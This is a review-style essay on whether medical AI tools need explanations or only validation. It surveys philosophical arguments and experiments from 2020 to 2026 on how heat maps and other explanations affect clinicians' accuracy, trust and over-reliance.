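Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the case for validation a philosophical basis in 2021, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They rely on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people are justified in believing a thermometer, for example, although few could explain how it works. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), summarize the argument as saying that clinicians are justified in believing an opaque system's results if its algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time.

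Reliability has to be tested, so an accurate but untested tool would not qualify. According to Theunissen and Browning, the tests include validating the system on new data and comparing it with its competitors and predecessors. Developers should also consult experts at every stage of the design.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can justify trust in the way validation can. If a second algorithm explains the first, the doctor has to trust the second algorithm as well, so the problem of opacity remains. This objection is strong against a heat map whose fidelity nobody has checked. It is weaker against a counterfactual that someone has confirmed by running the model again, and it doesn't apply to a model that doctors can read directly. Ferrario and Loi find Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency unclear, because it is called "not always necessary" in one place and "necessary,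 although not sufficient" in another. They think the first statement fits reliabilism better.

A larger difficulty is that a tool's reliability depends on which patients are counted. An X-ray tool may be reliable for standing patients, for example, but not for those lying in bed. A doctor needs the reliability figure that applies to her patient, but researchers can supply it only for groups they thought to test separately and that include enough patients. An explanation is most likely to be useful when a patient is unusual in a way the validation results don't cover.

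### Explanation or validation

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reduces the dispute to two positions. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if she receives a post-hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests required for drugs and devices.

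The Explanation View is that explanation is necessary for trust, while the Validation View is that validation is sufficient. They can't both be right about a validated black box without an explanation. But both could be wrong, because a clinician might need more than test results without needing an explanation of the output.

Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. She will want to know why this is better for her than a less drastic operation. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but Holm thinks that isn't enough for them to weigh the options together properly. He accepts that validation may be enough for other decisions.

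The example shows that the woman needs reasons, but it is less clear that they have to be the model's. A post-hoc explanation might show her that her age and the size of the tumor counted most, and she could correct either fact if it was wrong. But she still wouldn't know how long women like her live after each operation, or how often the cancer returns. She could get those answers from clinical studies, much as the FDA's example program for cancer drugs shows doctors the studies behind its ranking.

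Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor who has other knowledge about the treatment can explain her recommendation without the model's reasons, while a doctor who has none can't judge those reasons anyway. Many real cases fall between these two. A doctor may know enough to recognize a bad reason but not enough to have ranked the treatments herself, and an explanation is most useful to a doctor in that position.

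Blackman and Veerapen also argue that patients already consent to treatment without a full explanation. Doctors call an illness idiopathic when they can't find its cause, and they sometimes reach a diagnosis only by ruling out everything else. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They suspect a double standard, since writers on informed consent don't object to these diagnoses. But a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the illnesses she ruled out and the tests she used. This makes her diagnosis easier to scrutinize than a black box's output, even if she can't identify a mechanism.

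### Whether approximate explanations give real understanding

The Explanation View requires explanations that let a clinician understand an output. Babic and colleagues doubt that post-hoc methods can provide them. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because the user gets a plausible rationale that may have nothing to do with how the model worked, and is left with a false impression of knowing more. They also worry that changing a few pixels in an image could produce a very different explanation. After a mistake, investigators would be studying an approximation of the model when they need to know what the model itself did.

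Babic and colleagues suggest thinking of medical AI as a "credence good", something people use because they trust someone else's assessment of it. Many physicians know little about the trial behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts continue to scrutinize it. Babic and colleagues think that is enough. The comparison works only if someone has examined the AI tool as closely as experts examine drugs.

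Babic and colleagues would also let users change the inputs and see how the output responds. They compare this to a computer aid that a doctor and prospective parents can use together to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitating a baby who may be born at the edge of viability. Changing the inputs in this way comes close to a counterfactual explanation, which they class as post-hoc, but the user decides what to change and gets the answer from the model itself.

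*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate a model but argues that they can still be useful. Its main idea is "functional understanding", which a doctor has to some degree if she can predict how a change in the patient's data would change the output, whether or not she knows what happens inside the model. The paper cites one experiment in which explanations improved this ability, and another in which radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than those who saw only the black box's output.

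This is a good answer to the charge that the understanding must be fake, since a doctor who can predict a model's behavior does know something about it. It also replaces a vague word with something researchers can test. But Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also report experiments with discouraging results. In one, explanations without real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones, and in another, some explanations increased automation bias. Their paper shows that post-hoc explanations can help, which is enough to reject a blanket dismissal but not to support a requirement.

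They add that doctors already rely on one another's explanations, which are often biased and encourage overconfidence. That is true, but a hospital that installs a tool adds another source of bias. They also make more helpful practical suggestions, such as requiring doctors to record their own judgment before they see the tool's, or showing them several explanations instead of one.

Holm defends approximate explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. However, physicists know under what conditions the law becomes inaccurate, while radiologists usually have no such guide for a post-hoc explanation such as a heat map. Holm concedes that the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models, but he thinks it is too early to conclude that nobody will.

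### The cost of a readable model

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She thinks developers usually don't have to choose between a black box and an approximate explanation. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, she holds that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no interpretable model is as accurate.

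Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. The American defense research agency DARPA said in 2016 that there was "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and London's charge of a lethal prejudice depends on the trade-off being real in practice. Rudin argues that simple models do about as well as deep networks when the data consist of meaningful items, such as age or blood pressure. Developers can also see what a readable model is doing wrong and prepare the data better for the next version, so readability sometimes increases accuracy.

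Blackman and Veerapen reply with a short mathematical argument. Take every possible model for a task, of which only some are explainable. The best explainable model can't be better than the best model overall, because it belongs to both groups:

best accuracy among explainable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

Requiring explainability therefore costs something or nothing, but it can never improve on the best available accuracy.

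The argument is correct, but it is little help in making an actual choice. No developer has tried every possible model, and a hospital can only choose among the few that exist. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia study, the readable model did slightly better than the best opaque one they tested. A better black box may be possible, but it was not available to patients in 2015. The inequality also allows the loss of accuracy to be zero, and the loss was small for MedicalPatchNet, the readable X-ray model. For images and genetic sequences, however, Babic and colleagues expect a limit on complexity to reduce accuracy. How much accuracy a hospital gives up depends on the task and the two models being compared.

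Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a readable model can be a better choice than a more accurate black box, because a model helps patients only through what doctors do with it. Suppose a black box is right for 92 of 100 patients and a readable model for 88. If doctors distrust the black box and follow it for only half their patients, and their own judgment is right 80% of the time, they will be right for 86 patients. If they always follow the readable model, they will be right for 88. These figures are invented, but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite research in which people were more likely to reject advice from an algorithm they found opaque. They conclude that designers may have reason to build readable models even if doctors' preference for them is only a prejudice.

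The argument depends on how doctors behave, and they could behave differently. They might learn to use a good black box after seeing it work, or follow a readable model too readily because its reasons are easy to grasp. Patients may not prefer interpretability either. In a study of citizens' juries, participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also cite this study. They reject only the blanket rule that accuracy comes first, and do not want to ban black boxes.

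Babic and colleagues doubt the value of explanations, but they recommend readable models for decisions such as which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would accept lower accuracy so that everyone can see the rules in advance. For detecting abnormal heart rhythms, they would choose the more accurate black box. By 2026 the debate had moved some way toward Rudin's position. Mattioli and Pelillo write that recent interpretable models can match the best opaque ones, so the task is now to design systems that are both accurate and explainable.

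### Trust without checking

So far the dispute has been about when a doctor is justified in using an output. The prevailing view also holds that explanations lead to trust, but Ferrario and Loi argue that this is probably wrong for doctors. They start from the everyday idea that trusting someone means not watching over them; a parent who phones the babysitter every ten minutes, for example, doesn't trust the babysitter much. On their account, a doctor trusts a tool to the extent that she relies on it without monitoring it, and her trust is justified if she stopped checking because of good evidence that the tool is reliable.

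Ferrario and Loi use the account to describe four doctors, who differ in their evidence and in how much they check.

| | Checks the tool little | Checks the tool a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has good evidence that it is reliable | An experienced user who has learned its typical errors | A careful doctor who finds it useful but still looks for mistakes |
| Lacks such evidence | An enthusiast who likes the interface or believes her colleagues | A skeptic who started the job a few days ago |

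Only the experienced user has justified trust in the full sense. An explanation could increase such trust only if it gave the doctor evidence that the tool was reliable and so led her to check less. Ferrario and Loi think neither is likely, because test results are much better evidence of reliability, and explanations are useful mainly for helping a doctor look for errors, which is a form of checking.

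They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a tool about whether a skin lesion is cancer. He knows that the tool is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. He then sees from a heat map that the pixels that mattered most to the tool's answer are far from the lesion, which gives him a reason to follow his own judgment. The explanation may have led to a better decision, but it made him trust the tool less.

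Ferrario and Loi think explanations can still increase the *patient's* trust. A patient relies on a doctor who uses a tool, and the two together may be more reliable if the doctor doesn't trust the tool completely and can catch some of its mistakes. This can give the public one reason to trust medical AI.

A doctor's trust in a tool and her ability to catch its errors need not rise together, though the prevailing view treats them as if they do. An explanation that works may lead her to check more and trust less, so a survey that found lower trust after explanations were added could be good news. But this conclusion depends on the definition of trust. For Jacovi and Miller, a doctor who learns from explanations that a tool works for standing patients has gained trust in it for those patients. Ferrario and Loi would agree that she may now check those outputs less, but would say that later test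 results, not the explanations, justify this.

Ferrario and Loi's claim about patients is also uncertain. They argue that researchers can test a tool on thousands of cases but can't easily do the same for each doctor who uses it, so an explainable tool is a sign that the doctor and the tool are reliable together. This sign is good only if explanations help doctors catch more errors without leading them to reject more correct outputs. They say that their argument can't establish this and call for researchers to measure it.

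### Explaining the institution

Theunissen and Browning reject both of Holm's positions. They think an accuracy score is not enough and that clinicians need an "institutional explanation" of how people built and tested the system and how they will monitor it. It would cover the designers' aims, how clinicians took part, which patients the training data represent, and when the next audit is due.

They compare a heat map or an accuracy score to the consent form a patient signs before surgery. She accepts the form because she already trusts the long training, licensing and professional oversight behind the surgeon. The form doesn't create that trust. Heat maps and accuracy scores, they argue, likewise mean little to a doctor who has no reason to trust the people who produced the tool.

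They apply the idea to the pneumonia case, where asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. A post-hoc explanation would have listed asthma as a protective factor, leaving doctors as puzzled as before. Doctors needed to know that the model predicted what happens to patients *who receive the usual care for their condition*, which for people with asthma was unusually intensive. Every user could have learned this from a single sentence in the documentation. But someone had to discover the problem first, which required a model people could read.

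Theunissen and Browning also describe a friend of one of them who had finished a grueling course of chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make her cancer much less likely to return, and her clinicians pressed her to accept. They couldn't tell her how its developers had trained it, for which cancers it was most reliable, or when anyone had last evaluated it. With this information, none of which requires looking inside the model, she could have weighed the prediction against the suffering of another round. This is one anecdote, but it shows how little some clinicians may know about a tool they recommend.

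Much of this information resembles what American developers of health record software will no longer have to disclose under the new federal rule. A maker has an interest in describing its design process favorably, so an institutional explanation is only as reliable as the outside checks on it. A doctor also can't use it to check whether the tool has misread one patient's scar. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring would therefore give clinicians both kinds of explanation.

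### Advice and automated decisions

Blackman and Veerapen think clinical practice guidelines, which are published recommendations for treating a condition, are a better comparison for AI than drugs are. They cite estimates that about half of these recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Doctors routinely consult guidelines, weigh them against everything else they know about a patient, and depart from them when they see good reason. Blackman and Veerapen call guidelines "black boxes in their own right" and see no reason doctors could not treat an unexplained AI output the same way.

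The comparison with guidelines shows that doctors can use advice responsibly without knowing all the grounds for it. But a guideline specifies which patients a recommendation covers, so a doctor can check how it applies to her patient even if she doesn't know why the experts chose it. The FDA's example program for kidney failure passed the agency's test because it showed how the patient matched the guideline's conditions. With a black box, the doctor can't check the reasons for the advice or how it applies to her patient. The comparison also creates a problem for anyone who wants validation to replace explanation, since guideline recommendations that lack direct evidence would fail that standard too.

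Blackman and Veerapen's other main argument is that many authors confuse unexplained advice with automated decisions. One author they quote argues that justice requires patients to be able to understand and appeal against decisions about their care. This is a serious objection to a machine that decides alone, but if a doctor decides and uses the tool as one source among several, the patient can still ask her for reasons and challenge them. Blackman and Veerapen find a related mistake in authors who write as if using AI meant using *only* AI. They say that the case against fully automated black boxes, which rests on fairness and fundamental rights, doesn't apply to advice.

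The distinction between tools that advise and tools that decide is sound, and it matches how European law treats automated decisions. But in practice, a doctor with a full waiting room may accept nearly every output, and her patients are then not much better off than if the machine had decided. Whether a tool only advises depends on how often its users overrule it, which a hospital can find out from its records.

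Disagreement between doctor and tool is the hardest case for the view that validation can replace explanation. A record of past disagreements can help resolve a new one, so Herrmann and colleagues, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, go too far when they say that a doctor whose diagnosis contradicts a black box may have no rational way to resolve the conflict. Suppose the tool reports an 80% chance of pneumonia and the doctor is fairly sure that the patient's lungs are clear. If the hospital has tracked 50 similar disagreements and the tool was right in 35, the doctor has a good reason to reconsider. But if she thinks the tool has mistaken an old scar for an infection, those 35 cases may not settle the matter. She needs to know whether the scar affected the estimate. A faithful explanation could help her find out, as could running the tool again with the scar masked.

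## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions, 2020 to 2026

Only experiments can show whether doctors use explanations to catch AI errors, such as a misread scar. Researchers have compared the decisions clinicians make when given AI outputs with and without explanations. The gains from explanations have mostly been small. Some experiments found none, and in a few the clinicians did worse.

### What an explanation has to achieve

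Three numbers determine how often a doctor who uses a tool gets the right answer:

final accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × r

The tool is right in a proportion *a* of cases. The doctor is right in a proportion *s* of those cases, and in a proportion *r* of the cases where the tool is wrong. If she copied every output, *s* would be 1 and *r* would be 0, so she would be as accurate as the tool. If she always knew when to follow it and how to correct it, *s* and *r* would both be 1.

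Suppose a doctor reads X-rays for pneumonia with a tool's help, and her s is 0.90 and her r is 0.40. The hospital then adds red shading that makes every output more convincing, right or wrong. She now accepts more of the right answers, so s rises to 0.95, but she also corrects fewer of the wrong ones, so r falls to 0.25. If the tool is right in 80% of cases, her accuracy rises slightly:

- before: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80
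- after: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81

If the tool is right in only 60% of cases, the same shading makes her less accurate:

- before: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70
- after: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.67

With the shading, the clinician gains 5 percentage points on cases the tool gets right and loses 15 on cases it gets wrong, so the shading helps only if the tool is right in over 75% of cases. The table also includes a better kind of explanation, one that helps her recognize errors.

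| | s | r | Her accuracy if the tool is right in 80% of cases | Her accuracy if the tool is right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.90 | 0.40 | 80% | 70% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 0.95 | 0.25 | 81% | 67% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 0.92 | 0.55 | 85% | 77% |

These figures are invented, but they show what a trial has to measure. A researcher who tested the persuasive shading with the better tool would see accuracy rise by a point and might call the shading a success. If a hospital then installed it, but the tool was less accurate there because the patients differed from those in the trial, the shading would do harm. The researcher would have to report s and r separately to notice the problem.

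Even then, a low r alone would not prove that doctors rely on the tool too much, because images that a tool gets wrong are often hard for people too.

### When the tool is wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately included wrong AI outputs in a randomized experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 American clinicians who treat hospital patients, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

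Each clinician judged some cases alone, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions. For the biased models, the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

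| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with heat maps | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with heat maps | 9.1 points lower |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did about 2 points better than those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. Unlike the persuasive shading in the invented example, the heat maps did not make clinicians easier to mislead. But they gave little protection against a fault they were supposed to reveal, and most of the harm remained.

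The participants were not radiologists, and they judged written cases on a screen. People with more practice reading heat maps might have noticed more, but many hospital clinicians who receive such tools will have no more practice than these participants had.

An earlier experiment adds to the concern that explanations can persuade clinicians to accept wrong advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants to choose drugs for imaginary patients, with and without machine-learning recommendations. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy overall. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians were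 significantly less accurate than they had been on their own.

The clinicians in the comparison group had no recommendation, so some of the harm must be due to the wrong recommendation and not to its explanation. Still, most designers aim for explanations that are easy to read, and here an easy-to-read explanation did not stop clinicians from following bad advice.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes another experiment in its survey of earlier work. Radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate than those who saw only a black box's output, but they overruled the model less often when it was wrong. This seems to roughly match the second row of the invented table. It is probably the lung-lesion experiment that Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite in defense of post-hoc explanations. If so, their best example of a helpful explanation also shows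 more reliance on wrong outputs. The radiologists' patients would still benefit on average, provided the model stayed as accurate as it was in the experiment.

Some well-designed experiments can't detect this problem. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed physicians X-rays with diagnostic advice, sometimes with a mark on the image. They told the physicians that the advice came from either an AI or a radiologist. The physicians were most accurate when the image was marked and they believed the advice came from an AI. Those who didn't specialize in reading X-rays benefited most. But all of the advice was correct, so the experiment measured s but not r.

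In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for patients in written cases. For each case, a doctor saw either no further information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with a simple list of the features that mattered most. The AI's suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence.

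This result is evidence that explanations don't always persuade. It is weak evidence on whether they improve decisions, because moving toward the AI's dose helps the patient only when that dose is better than the doctor's own. The result may also depend on the kind of explanation. A list of important features contains mostly what an experienced doctor already knows, such as that blood pressure matters when choosing a drug that raises it.

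### Moles, insulin and breast scans

Three more recent experiments compared explained and unexplained outputs in the same clinicians. All three used a fixed order, with the unexplained outputs first.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) report the most favorable result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images each, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw each image with only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again with an added explanation, which named visible features dermatologists use to recognize melanomas and moles and outlined them on the image.

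The average of the dermatologists' accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Their years of experience in dermatology made no measurable difference to how much they gained.

Because the explanations always came second, some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues did not tell the dermatologists that the images were repeats, and they cite research in which physicians were poor at recognizing medical images they had seen before. Memory is therefore an unlikely reason, but the dermatologists may have been more careful the second time. Showing the explanations first to a random half of the group would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order. In a subgroup of 25 who took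 part on site, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. This gain was close to the overall gain but not statistically significant, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the main result.

The overall gain combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it could reflect better judgment or simply more agreement. In the cases with eye-tracking data, the dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times out of 753 without explanations and 95 times with them. The AI alone scored 86.5% on the test set the images came from. Dermatologists who followed such a tool a little more often would become more accurate even if they learned nothing from its explanations.

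The eye-tracking was meant to measure how hard the dermatologists were looking. Their eyes rested on an average of 14.2 points per image when they agreed with the unexplained AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. The dermatologists therefore looked harder when they disagreed, by about the same amount in both phases. The averages may be higher with explanations only because there was more on the screen to look at.

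The network gave the diagnosis and the features in separate parts of its output, so the features on the screen had not necessarily determined the diagnosis. They may have contributed to the gain by reminding dermatologists what to look for. That would be useful to patients, but a printed checklist might provide some of the same benefit.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of an AI's insulin dose recommendations. The study used records from 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each patient. Eight clinicians chose doses in three steps, at least a week apart: first alone, then with the AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and an explanation.

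| | Average difference from the specialists' dose | Average confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate at the last step than at the first. The improvement in accuracy from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, although their confidence rose by another 0.7 points at that step. The four junior clinicians accounted for most of the gain in accuracy over the whole experiment. The four senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but they also became more confident.

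The explanations came from an extension of SHAP that also reports the effects of pairs of features. This addresses the problem in the lactate and heart rate example, where the separate contributions did not show their combined effect. But He and colleagues also changed the explanations to fit medical knowledge, which creates a new problem.

In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason to give less insulin, which makes no medical sense. The researchers added a rule that made the explanation count it as a reason to give more. With several such rules, the share of explanation items that experts rated fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

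The rules applied to the explanation, not to the model that chose the dose. If the original explanation was wrong about the model, the rule may have corrected it. But if the model really had treated the rise in blood sugar as a reason for less insulin, the rule concealed an error that the doctor needed to see. The experts rated whether an explanation was plausible, not whether it was faithful to the model, so their ratings can't be used to determine which happened.

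In a further test with ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's dose but, without the clinicians' knowledge, replaced its explanation with nonsense by shuffling the features and their contributions. An expert checked that the result was not accidentally plausible. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations and did not just feel reassured by having one. But the "benefit" score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who sensibly becomes less sure after seeing a nonsensical explanation may score lower. Ten cases are also too few to show how often a bad explanation would lead to a worse dose.

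The least favorable result comes from Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*. They asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of the breast as healthy, benign or malignant. After a round without AI, the clinicians went through four rounds of ten images in which the tool gave more and more information:

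1. a diagnosis alone
2. a probability for each of the three diagnoses
3. the probabilities and the tumor's estimated location
4. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked within the location

The clinicians were right about 74% of the time when the tool showed only a diagnosis, and adding probabilities made almost no difference. When the tool also showed the location, their accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points and stayed there in the last round. They were still more accurate in every round with AI than in the round without it. In the last round, they took longer and found the tool harder to understand.

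Fatigue could have caused some of this decline, since the rounds with the most information came last. The rounds may also have differed in difficulty. In the third round the clinicians agreed with the AI about as much as in the first but were right less often, as would be expected if the AI had made more mistakes on those images. The result is a reason to test location markings before adding them to a tool, but it doesn't establish that they do harm.

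Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report further results, apparently from the same 28 people. When the tool gave its diagnosis a probability below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took more time. Doctors ought to treat an uncertain output this way, and a number was enough to make them do so. The researchers also write in their summary that high probabilities substantially increased trust, but the increase was not statistically significant in their analysis.

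### How strong the evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues screened 9,305 records up to November 2025 and included 51 studies in their review of explanations in medical imaging. At the last stage they rejected 90 papers because no health professional had taken part in evaluating the explanations. They call the remaining research "methodologically fragile".

Not all of the 51 studies were trials, and some asked clinicians to rate the usefulness of heat maps without comparing them to anything. The reviewers treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well it was designed, though they admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. By the same standard, the insulin experiment would count as high-risk because it had eight clinicians, while the dermatology experiment would not be marked down for its size.

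The reviewers found several studies in which clinicians both liked the explanations and made better decisions when the tool showed similar past cases or named features that clinicians themselves use. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved only clinicians' opinions of the tool. The dermatology result fits this pattern. But the pattern comes mostly from comparing studies that used different tools and tasks, and randomly assigning clinicians to one kind of explanation or the other would give stronger evidence.

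Many developers never test explanations on people. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI for heart disease. Almost half of the studies had no evaluation of the explanations, and only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

Testing whether explanations help clinicians notice a tool's errors is also difficult because good tools make few errors. A dermatologist who judges 16 images with a tool that is right 86.5% of the time will see about two wrong outputs. Researchers can add more errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did, but participants who see many errors may become warier than they would be at work. The alternative is to recruit far more clinicians or observe them for much longer. None of the experiments described here followed patients to see whether they benefited.

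Together, the experiments indicate that explanations can improve decisions in some tasks, particularly if they direct attention to features that clinicians already know how to judge. None shows convincingly that explanations make clinicians much better at catching a tool's mistakes, the main benefit that supporters of the prevailing view expect. The evidence is also too thin to show that explanations generally make over-reliance worse.

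### What clinicians say they want

Most clinicians favor explanations when asked about them in general terms. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in early 2025, of 57 clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine at one American health system. Forty-five (79%) agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, and the same number agreed that relying on AI too much is a risk to patients.

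The clinicians' trust depended heavily on how ill the patient was. Three-quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Only 22 of the 57 clinicians had used AI in their clinical work, so most were predicting how they would react. The researchers could not calculate the response rate, and clinicians with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part.

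For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians who regularly read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most had no particular wish to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor preferred to know less, saying that doctors already have too much to take in.

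These clinicians were used to inaccurate tools. ECG machines have printed automatic interpretations for decades, and several interviewees had learned early in their training to ignore them. One described the terror of seeing an automatic report of a heart attack and being unable to find it on the recording. An explanation might help in that kind of disagreement, yet most of the group asked first for machines that made fewer mistakes.

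The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A clinician can believe that understanding a tool would increase her trust in it and still not need that understanding if the tool has an excellent record. The British interviewers also defined explainability as being able to follow every step an algorithm takes to produce its output. That is more than any heat map offers, and few busy doctors would want it. Many of the same clinicians liked the ECGs they saw with the important parts colored in.

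One clinician explained that seeing the system had found and colored part of the recording "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". This is a fair description of persuasion, since a system can color the right part of a recording and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Intensive care staff in Australia also put accuracy first. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The researchers showed the clinicians real alerts with two explanations from different methods, which sometimes gave different reasons for the same alert. The clinicians were not very concerned about these differences. They would respond to an alert by examining the patient and looking for the cause themselves anyway.

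This is a sensible way to use an alarm, and it suggests that disagreement between explanation methods matters less when the next step is to examine the patient than when it is to give a drug. However, every alert in the interviews was correct, so Rahman and colleagues could not learn how the clinicians would have reacted to a false alarm with a convincing or strange reason attached.

The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first meet a tool, and less once they have seen it work. This is plausible, and *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that trust among 16 HIV care staff was conditional and developed over time. But neither study followed clinicians as they got used to a working tool, so both findings are mostly clinicians' predictions about themselves. Each Australian participant gave one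 interview, and none had used an AI tool of this kind. The HIV staff saw a mock-up with three patients whose risk levels were only illustrations.

Several interviewees in Australia thought explanations would be more useful to junior staff than to senior staff. The insulin experiment gives this some support, since the junior clinicians gained more. But they were also the most easily misled by the shuffled explanations, so the people who need explanations most may be the least able to tell when one is wrong.

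Clinicians also differ over what form an explanation should take. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred a SHAP chart because it was easy to take in. They liked counterfactuals because these seemed to suggest actions they could take. They found the third, a short rule stating which values were enough to produce the prediction, too superficial.

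These preferences are a poor guide to which explanation is safest, given what a SHAP chart leaves out and how easily readers can mistake a counterfactual for treatment advice. Haas and colleagues themselves warn that doctors should be careful when deriving treatment from a counterfactual. The same caution applies to explanations written by language models, which are even easier to read.

For some decisions, clinicians may want evidence for the treatment rather than an explanation of the model. Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians about mock-up alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid for certain patients with infections. Seven preferred the version that linked the recommendation to evidence. The study reports in the FDA's cancer-drug example likewise support the treatment without explaining the model.

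### Why more trust does not mean better decisions

A rise in reported trust after a developer adds explanations doesn't show that clinicians' decisions have improved. Developers still have a good reason to care about trust, because a tool can't help if nobody uses it, and surveys can identify what puts clinicians off.

In the invented example, suppose again that the tool is right in 60% of cases and that each case is a yes-or-no question, so rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer. Without an explanation, the doctor follows the tool in 78% of cases and is right in 70%. With the persuasive explanation, she follows it in 87% of cases and is right in 67%. With the explanation that exposes errors, she follows it in 73% of cases and is right in 77%. If her reported trust reflects how often she follows the tool, she would report the most trust in a survey when given the persuasive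 explanation, even though it harms her patients.

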